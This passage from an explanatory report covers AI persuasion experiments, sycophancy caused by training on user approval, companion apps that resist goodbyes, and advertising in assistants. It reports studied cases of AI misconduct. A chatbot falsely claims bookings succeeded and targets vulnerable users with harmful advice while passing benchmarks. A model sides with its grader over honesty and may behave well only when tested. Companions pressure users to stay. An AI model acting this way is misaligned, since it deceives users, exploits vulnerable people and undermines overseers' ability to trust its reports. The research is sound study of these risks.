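That leaves the possibility that people mostly respond to the same arguments. Research on political messages had suggested this before language models existed, and a recent comparison of AI with human persuaders is consistent with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) grouped participants by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and the AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 groups. The study didn't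 measure responses to particular arguments, so people could still differ in which arguments persuaded them.

A model that writes at length may not need information about the reader, because it can give all the main arguments and let each reader find the one that appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why conversations with more factual claims are more persuasive. In the debates, GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which arguments to make. Personal data might be more useful when space is short, although it did not make the 200-word messages more persuasive.

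An AI without a profile still learns about the person during the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a similar model. Some of that advantage may have come from the model answering the person's own objections, which would be personalisation without any stored data. Comparing AIs with and without a profile measures only the value of knowing the person in advance.

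The effects on political opinions are probably small mainly because people respond similarly, and partly because profiles were used poorly. Similarity explains less about products, because tastes differ more. A sociable traveller and a solitary one want different things from a weekend in Rome, and the personalised advertisements did best there.

All these experiments also fixed the topic in advance and then tested whether personal data improved the message. Someone who wanted to exploit a profile might use it to decide whom to approach, with which offer, and when. For example, the shoe advertisement held back until Sunday evening relies on timing and can work without a new argument.

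### What people do after the conversation

Nearly all research on personalised AI persuasion measures what people say. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), about a chatbot that secretly adapts to physiological signals, distinguishes how persuasive people find the chatbot from how much their attitudes change. Earlier studies gave reason for this distinction, because changing a chatbot's personality or emotional tone affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

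*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether conversations with an AI model led people to sign real petitions. Most of the 14,779 British adults in the study talked to the model for a few minutes about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group discussed something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

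The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was only 0.05.

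Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of personalised messages urgently need to measure behaviour, because results for attitudes could be misleading. The advice is sound, but the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.5. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

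Personal data may matter more for choosing whom to contact than for tailoring the message. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. A campaign with personal data could therefore do well by finding sympathisers who had not yet acted, even if it sent them all the same message. Experiments on personalised arguments would not detect that benefit.

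Few field tests isolate the effect of personalisation. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which everyone received a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use, and some also received personalised nudges written by a language model. Meters recorded what people used, and contact continued over time, so the design avoids two weaknesses of the political experiments. But many people already want to save hot water, and advice based on their own consumption is useful to them. A similar trial that urged people towards something they were unsure about would be better evidence about steering.

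### More capable models without personal data

A model doesn't need personal data about Amina to persuade her. In the 2025 experiments, several other factors affected persuasiveness more than personalisation did.

| Change to the model | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computation in the main training | 1.59 points |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 points |
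| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 points |

The last two rows concern post-training, which is any training after the main phase, when a model learns from a vast amount of text. For the fourth row, the researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, equal to the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

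Larger models were reliably more persuasive when researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had tuned differently, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. Greater general ability therefore tends to help, but a company, or someone with a small open model, can gain more by training for persuasion.

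Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

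The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The models normally wrote almost 300 words within a second. When they had to write about as much as a debater, some 50 words a message, and take about a minute and a half over each message, they did no better than the coached debaters.

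An AI's persuasive advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply, not from unusual psychological insight. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. The restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more.

In a final experiment, AI also outperformed humans at raising money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. The fundraisers were experienced at asking for donations, but they may be better at it face to face than in a chat window.

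### Persuasion and accuracy

If the volume of claims persuades people, a model directed to persuade might fill its messages with false claims, as happened in the 2025 experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it became more persuasive, but the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The newer version of GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would produce almost 30 per cent inaccurate claims, compared with 16 per cent on average.

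The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, and it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims, so a company might be able to reduce it without losing much persuasive power.

More capable models aren't necessarily less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. In the 2026 comparison with humans, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The fall in accuracy depends more on how companies train and instruct their models than on how capable the models are.

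People's own judgment gives them little protection against false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were as closely associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. People could learn from an honest, well-informed AI, but they couldn't easily tell it from a careless one.

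### What consenting, paid participants cannot show

These experiments probably overstate the effect of a single conversation in ordinary life. Participants were paid volunteers, so they sat through long, fact-filled exchanges about policies they might otherwise have ignored. An advertiser or a political campaign has to win that attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches usually varies much more than how persuasive it is.

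The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A change of nearly two points months after one chat is still notable, particularly since the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

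In other respects, the experiments may understate what an assistant could do. Participants had no history with the AI and no reason to rely on it. Amina might give more weight to an assistant that has helped her for a year, especially on a question she has asked it herself. The assistant would also not need to win an argument if she let it choose a product for her. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) addresses part of this by studying how warmth and references to a user's circumstances affect trust and reliance, which most political experiments do not measure.

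Researchers also can't ethically search a participant's private messages for the night she feels most alone and test a sales pitch on her that night. The stakes in their experiments are usually a £1 bonus, a petition or an opinion about public policy, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most of the work uses American and British participants. Such experiments could find a small average effect even if the effect on a few people at vulnerable moments is large.

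The experiments also don't show what happens when an AI keeps trying to persuade someone about the same subject. They mostly measure one conversation, or several on different subjects, while an assistant could return to the same subject every day and remember which arguments had failed. Repetition might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of it and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

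## What happens when AI is trained on users' approval

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which view to promote. A model could also learn to influence people without being told to, because developers train models partly on users' approval, and a model can sometimes win approval without giving a good answer.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Developers collect approval in two main ways. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or people (often paid annotators) compare two answers to the same question and choose one. Nobody could rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. A common formula is

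P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves.

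Suppose Amina asks an AI whether skipping breakfast is a good way to get faster. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.9 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.2w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.5. A developer who raised w from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore get a more flattering model without intending to.

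This is close to how X ranks posts, by adding up predicted reactions with a weight on each. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas training changes what the model writes. AI developers also reward things users don't judge, such as whether a program passes its tests. Personal advice has no such test, so approval probably has more influence there. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than watch time, but users give it before they find out whether the advice was any good.

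### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training that rewards almost nothing but approval. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a method that needs no separate reward model.

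In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging theft, violence and drug use. In another, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, so the chatbot learned to claim it had booked their trip. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were considering something harmful, such as smoking. Larger models from Google's Gemma family developed similar behaviour.

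Since every simulated user rewarded these answers, the results mostly confirm that training produces what it rewards. In a more worrying experiment, Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful support. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful support and the other 98 per cent proper advice. It told them apart by a description of each user's character, which hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions differed in some other way.

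Some invented approval rates show why training would favour this.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the vulnerable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper advice for everyone | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Harmful support for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful support for the vulnerable only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Targeting the vulnerable users gives the highest average approval, but only by one percentage point, so a company that tracked this average would see a slightly better product. Standard tests didn't reveal the targeting either. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

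The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so it could make a developer falsely confident.

They then used another model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often worked better, but the chatbot could still learn from borderline conversations that the other model let through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from taking their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

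When the researchers let the chatbot reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A developer who searched the reasoning for malicious plans would have found very few.

The experiments can't show how common such behaviour is in commercial products, because no company is known to train an assistant on approval alone and the simulated users behaved as the researchers instructed. Training the chatbot to plan over up to ten steps didn't make it noticeably more harmful, though the researchers attributed this to unstable training. Their argument relies on the 2 per cent result, because that result requires only a few real users to reward answers that are bad for them.

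This kind of targeting is harder to learn from paid annotators' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When its own users do the rating, the current conversation and the assistant's memory of earlier ones can reveal who is easy to win over.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented commercial case, the feedback came from real users. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. ChatGPT was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode,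 put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when tested separately. OpenAI later wrote that, in its early assessment, the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also added to it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

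The update had also passed OpenAI's review. It did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, so it was relying on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the sycophancy.

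A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company's account gives no results from retraining the model without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the fault in its own training, and its explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier.

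### Where else sycophancy comes from

User ratings are only one possible source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked at three. It counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or challenge.

In three public collections of people's choices between AI answers, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this was a preference for agreement with valid claims, which is harmless. The collections differed most when users were wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote for the answer they like. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in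 five countries to study differences in values, people chose the less agreeable answer to such claims more often, by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter. That is fair for human feedback as a whole, but in Chatbot Arena, the dataset that most resembles users rating their own assistant, people did tend to reward agreement with bad claims.

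Developers also use language models as judges in training. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write a marking scheme for each. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided awkward corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model with each scheme. These models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases on average, compared with 37.9 per cent for a model trained with a neutral scheme and 36.9 per cent for those trained with schemes that rewarded the opposite values. The effect was small, and schemes based on randomly chosen values could raise or lower the rate. Even so, a company that stopped using user ratings could still introduce some flattery through a well-meant marking scheme.

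The largest effect required no training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect was a little over half as large when a long conversation about maths and science came between the profile and the question.

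An assistant's memory adds a profile much like this one to its system prompt. Personal data did little to make AI more persuasive in political experiments, but it may make an assistant less likely to tell its user that she is wrong. The users in this study were invented, and the researchers wrote the questions to encourage models to agree, so the 7 points don't describe ordinary use.

### Models that aim to please their grader

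A grader is whatever scores a model's answers in training, whether a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests. A model might do well in training because it has learned to do what users and developers want, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developer's. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The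 other set reversed these preferences. If each copy does what the grader prefers according to its own documents, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
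|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. During training, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users on coding style.

This is indirect evidence about flattery, because the grader in the documents was an automated program and all the tasks involved coding. The versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. But if users' ratings are part of the reward, a model that tries to satisfy its grader may seek their approval by whatever means work. This behaviour could also be hard to correct. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour might only teach such a model which situations carry a penalty,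 so it could stop flattering people in tests and continue elsewhere.

### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models flattered people who asked for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier. In Meta's more recent tests, the rate of inappropriate agreement when models had no profile of the user ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent across models, so an average for AI as a whole is no longer very informative.

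Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants also rated the flattering version's answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher. They were about equally likely to describe either version as objective or fair. According to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that flattery affects people even when they recognise it, and that they don't realise it is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

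The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explains that the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference could come from one group being scolded. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

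*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but this result is a reason to suspect that scolding affected their findings.

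In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

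Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. When rating how understood they felt, participants in the neutral group scored the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the chatbot. In the flattering group, the difference was 0.13 points. That group also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot.

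The drop in satisfaction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. The study also used topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm. On the other hand, the chatbot had no memory between conversations. An assistant with memory might make people feel better understood, and many people will use one for much longer than the study's three weeks.

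In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a benefit, and the flattering chatbot may be a good choice for someone who wants comfort after a bad day. But developers who train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can't tell from a rating alone whether the user felt understood or received good advice.

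### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots also try to keep the conversation going. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and most earn more when people use them more. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, the companion responded with an emotional appeal or pressure to stay in 37 per cent of cases. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did so.

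To test whether these replies worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five replies modelled on those used by the apps. Participants could leave at any point after that.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
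| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Participants who saw a hint of something left to say kept writing because they were curious, while those who got the other replies wrote more partly because they were angry. Enjoyment wasn't what kept them there. Among 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two-fifths replied politely, as they might to a person. A company that counted messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

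The tactics are overt, since anyone can see that a companion is begging. They still count as manipulation in the broader sense because they exploit people's manners and curiosity to override a decision those people have just made.

The audit can't show what caused the behaviour. Companies could have written it into the companions' instructions, or training for engagement could have produced it. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a clingy or possessive character might be behaving as its fans expect. But Flourish shows that an app can offer companionship without these tactics. The experiment was also a single session with an unfamiliar companion, so we can infer little from it about somebody who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

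### Whether lost trust or better testing will stop it

A company that flatters or pesters its users may lose them. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive replies. The promise of one more thing to say, which was neither needy nor coercive, had kept people longest. A company that learned from cancellations might therefore drop the needy and coercive replies but keep this more effective tactic.

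The same may be true of flattery. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the behaviour was so obvious, but participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering chatbot more. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral answers. Participants readily noticed tactics such as invented authority or intrusive questions, but they often mistook flattery for ordinary chatbot politeness. Most resisted the manipulation they recognised, though a few preferred it because it was comforting or convenient. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is, but it suggests that users will punish only the cruder kinds of manipulation.

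Testing by developers is a more promising check. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users in trials liked it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found very low rates of inappropriate agreement in some Claude models, which shows that a capable assistant doesn't have to flatter.

An average rate could still hide a problem like the one Williams and colleagues created, where the model behaved well with 98 per cent of users. Nobody has shown that a commercial assistant singles out vulnerable people, and real users may rarely reward harmful advice as consistently as the simulated ones did. A developer could check by asking a model the same question many times, changing only its memory so that the user seems independent in one version and lonely or easily led in another. Williams and colleagues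 used a similar comparison to reveal the problem in their own chatbot. They caution that general tests may miss the cues a model has learned to respond to, so those who hold its training conversations are best placed to look.

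## How advertising is entering AI assistants

A company that trains its assistant on users' approval has only those users to please until it also sells advertising to customers who want them to buy something. Microsoft was early to do this, putting advertisements into Bing Chat (now Copilot) in 2023 (Tang and Shin, 2026, *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*).

### Which assistants carry advertisements

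Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, compared the main assistants using the companies' help, privacy and news pages as of 6 December 2026.

| Assistant | Advertisements in the chat | Data that can influence advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On the Free and Go plans, in 89 countries | Current chat and rough location; with personalisation, also past chats, memory and clicks on advertisements |
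| Microsoft Copilot | For signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; with personalisation, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data |
| Google's AI search | Inside the AI answer only in English, in 12 countries | The search; with personalisation, the user's Google advertising profile |
| Amazon's Alexa | Sponsored products in shopping chats, conversational advertisements on Alexa+ | Activity on Amazon |
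| Meta AI | None | Chats influence advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |
| Gemini app | None yet | Google doesn't use chats by default |

Claude and Perplexity carry no ads, and Zoltan lists neither as using its chats to target ads elsewhere. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free, while Perplexity tried advertising in 2024 and phased it out in late 2025. The Gemini app may not stay ad-free for long, since Google was reportedly recruiting someone to add ads. Grok's developer promised advertisers in August 2025 that they could pay for placement, but Zoltan found no evidence that this had launched.

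Meta uses what people type or say to Meta AI to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. When it announced this in October 2025, it said that conversations would also influence which posts people see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

Meta leaves out topics it lists as sensitive, and the practice doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, Zoltan found no setting that turns it off.

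Conversations could make the feed better at serving considered preferences. If Amina tells Meta AI that she wants to spend less on running gear, a feed that took this into account would show her fewer shoes. But a feed that registered only an interest in running gear would show her more, as in Meta's hiking example.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can do more for people if they let it see their bank records and health information. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* that Meta has promised to store such data so that even Meta can't access it. If the protection works as described, Meta can't mine the data for advertising, but Hutchinson expects the company's privacy record to make people hard to convince.

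### From a prompt to an advertisement in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for users, the company shows no advertisements to accounts it believes belong to under-18s, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. If Amina, who uses the free plan in the United States, asks ChatGPT which shoes to buy for her marathon, she can see an advertisement because shoes aren't a sensitive topic. She probably wouldn't see one if she asked about losing weight by skipping breakfast, because that question concerns health.

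The system then looks for advertisements that fit the conversation. A shoe shop, for example, writes context hints that describe the conversations where its product might be relevant, because it can't just buy the word "marathon". OpenAI tells advertisers in *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* that these hints guide the matching but don't guarantee a place in any particular conversation. The system also considers the advertisement's text and the page it links to.

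*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes two test campaigns by the news site 404 Media. Both ads began "ChatGPT isn't private" and linked to the site's report on contractors who read users' chats. The context hint described people asking about privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or current technology. An advertiser can therefore target people with a particular worry, as long as OpenAI doesn't treat the subject as sensitive.

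Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. When it is on, the system can also use Amina's past chats and memories. It might favour a shop that sells wide shoes because she mentioned months ago that most pairs are too narrow. If she turns personalisation off, the system uses only the current chat and basic details such as her location and language.

Advertisers can also use their own data. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how to upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI compares with its users' accounts. The advertiser can then show a campaign only to people on the list, exclude them from it, or bid more to reach them.

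If several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI holds what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It gives no formula, but auctions of this kind usually work like this:

score = maximum bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Suppose one shop bids up to $5 a click and has a relevance of 0.5, while a second bids $4 and has a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.5 and 3.2, so the second shop wins and pays 2.5/0.8, or about $3.13, if Amina clicks. But suppose the first shop already has Amina's email address on a list of past customers and has doubled its bid for them (OpenAI permits multipliers of up to ten). Its score rises to 5, so its advertisement wins despite being less relevant, and the shop pays 3.2/0.5, or $6.40, if she clicks.

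This is a change from OpenAI's original plan. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would put the most relevant advertisement first and didn't mention bids.

The winner appears in a labelled box below the answer. ChatGPT has no access to the box unless Amina asks about it. In October 2026, OpenAI also started showing advertisements while ChatGPT generates images.

### What happens after the click

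To find out whether Amina bought anything, the shop can install OpenAI's pixel, code that reports what visitors do on the shop's website. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes a test of this tracking on an Android phone. ChatGPT created an identifier linked to the user's account and stored it in the browser as a cookie. Twelve commercial websites, including Wayfair and Coursera, then sent the identifier back to OpenAI along with information about the page.

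OpenAI can therefore connect some of what people do on other websites to their ChatGPT accounts. The code scrambles names and email addresses before sending them, but sends postcodes unchanged. In wider traffic, Buchodi also saw page addresses that named a medical condition or led to a debt service. The method doesn't work on iPhones, and only about one in five ChatGPT sessions set it up, so the record will have large gaps.

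OpenAI promises that advertisers never see users' conversations and get only totals, such as the number of clicks. That promise doesn't cover the data that the pixel sends from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI also says that it chooses advertisements using information that stays within ChatGPT. Yet in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it describes the pixel as important for both measuring and optimising campaigns, so purchases on other sites evidently affect how it delivers at least some advertisements.

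### Limits on targeting and the exceptions in Europe

An uploaded list must match at least 25,000 ChatGPT users before an advertiser can target it or bid more for the people on it. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. OpenAI doesn't reveal who matched, and the company usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. OpenAI's terms bar lists bought from data brokers, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026).

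The minimum list size stops advertisers from targeting one named person, but it doesn't set a minimum for how many people see the advertisement. A lender with a list of 30,000 past customers could add a context hint about overdue bills. Unless OpenAI treated overdue bills as a sensitive subject, the campaign might reach mainly the customers who had mentioned them.

Turning off personalisation may not remove a user from these lists. *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that the setting's text refers to past chats, activity and preferences but not to uploaded data.

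OpenAI announced the launch of ChatGPT advertisements in 31 European countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). It doesn't yet personalise advertisements in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Advertisements there depend on the current chat, location and language. OpenAI's *Create campaigns for ChatGPT* also tells advertisers to avoid uploaded lists in both places, which suggests OpenAI regards the lists as a form of personalisation. OpenAI's exception doesn't cover British users, although Meta's does.

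### When the promotion is inside the answer

OpenAI's most important promise is that advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers. The company says advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and advertisers can't alter or rank what the model writes. Zoltan warns readers to treat this as a promise, because nobody outside OpenAI can verify it. Outsiders could look for bias by asking the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, using accounts with and without advertisements. This might catch a crude bias, but a slight one would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary model update.

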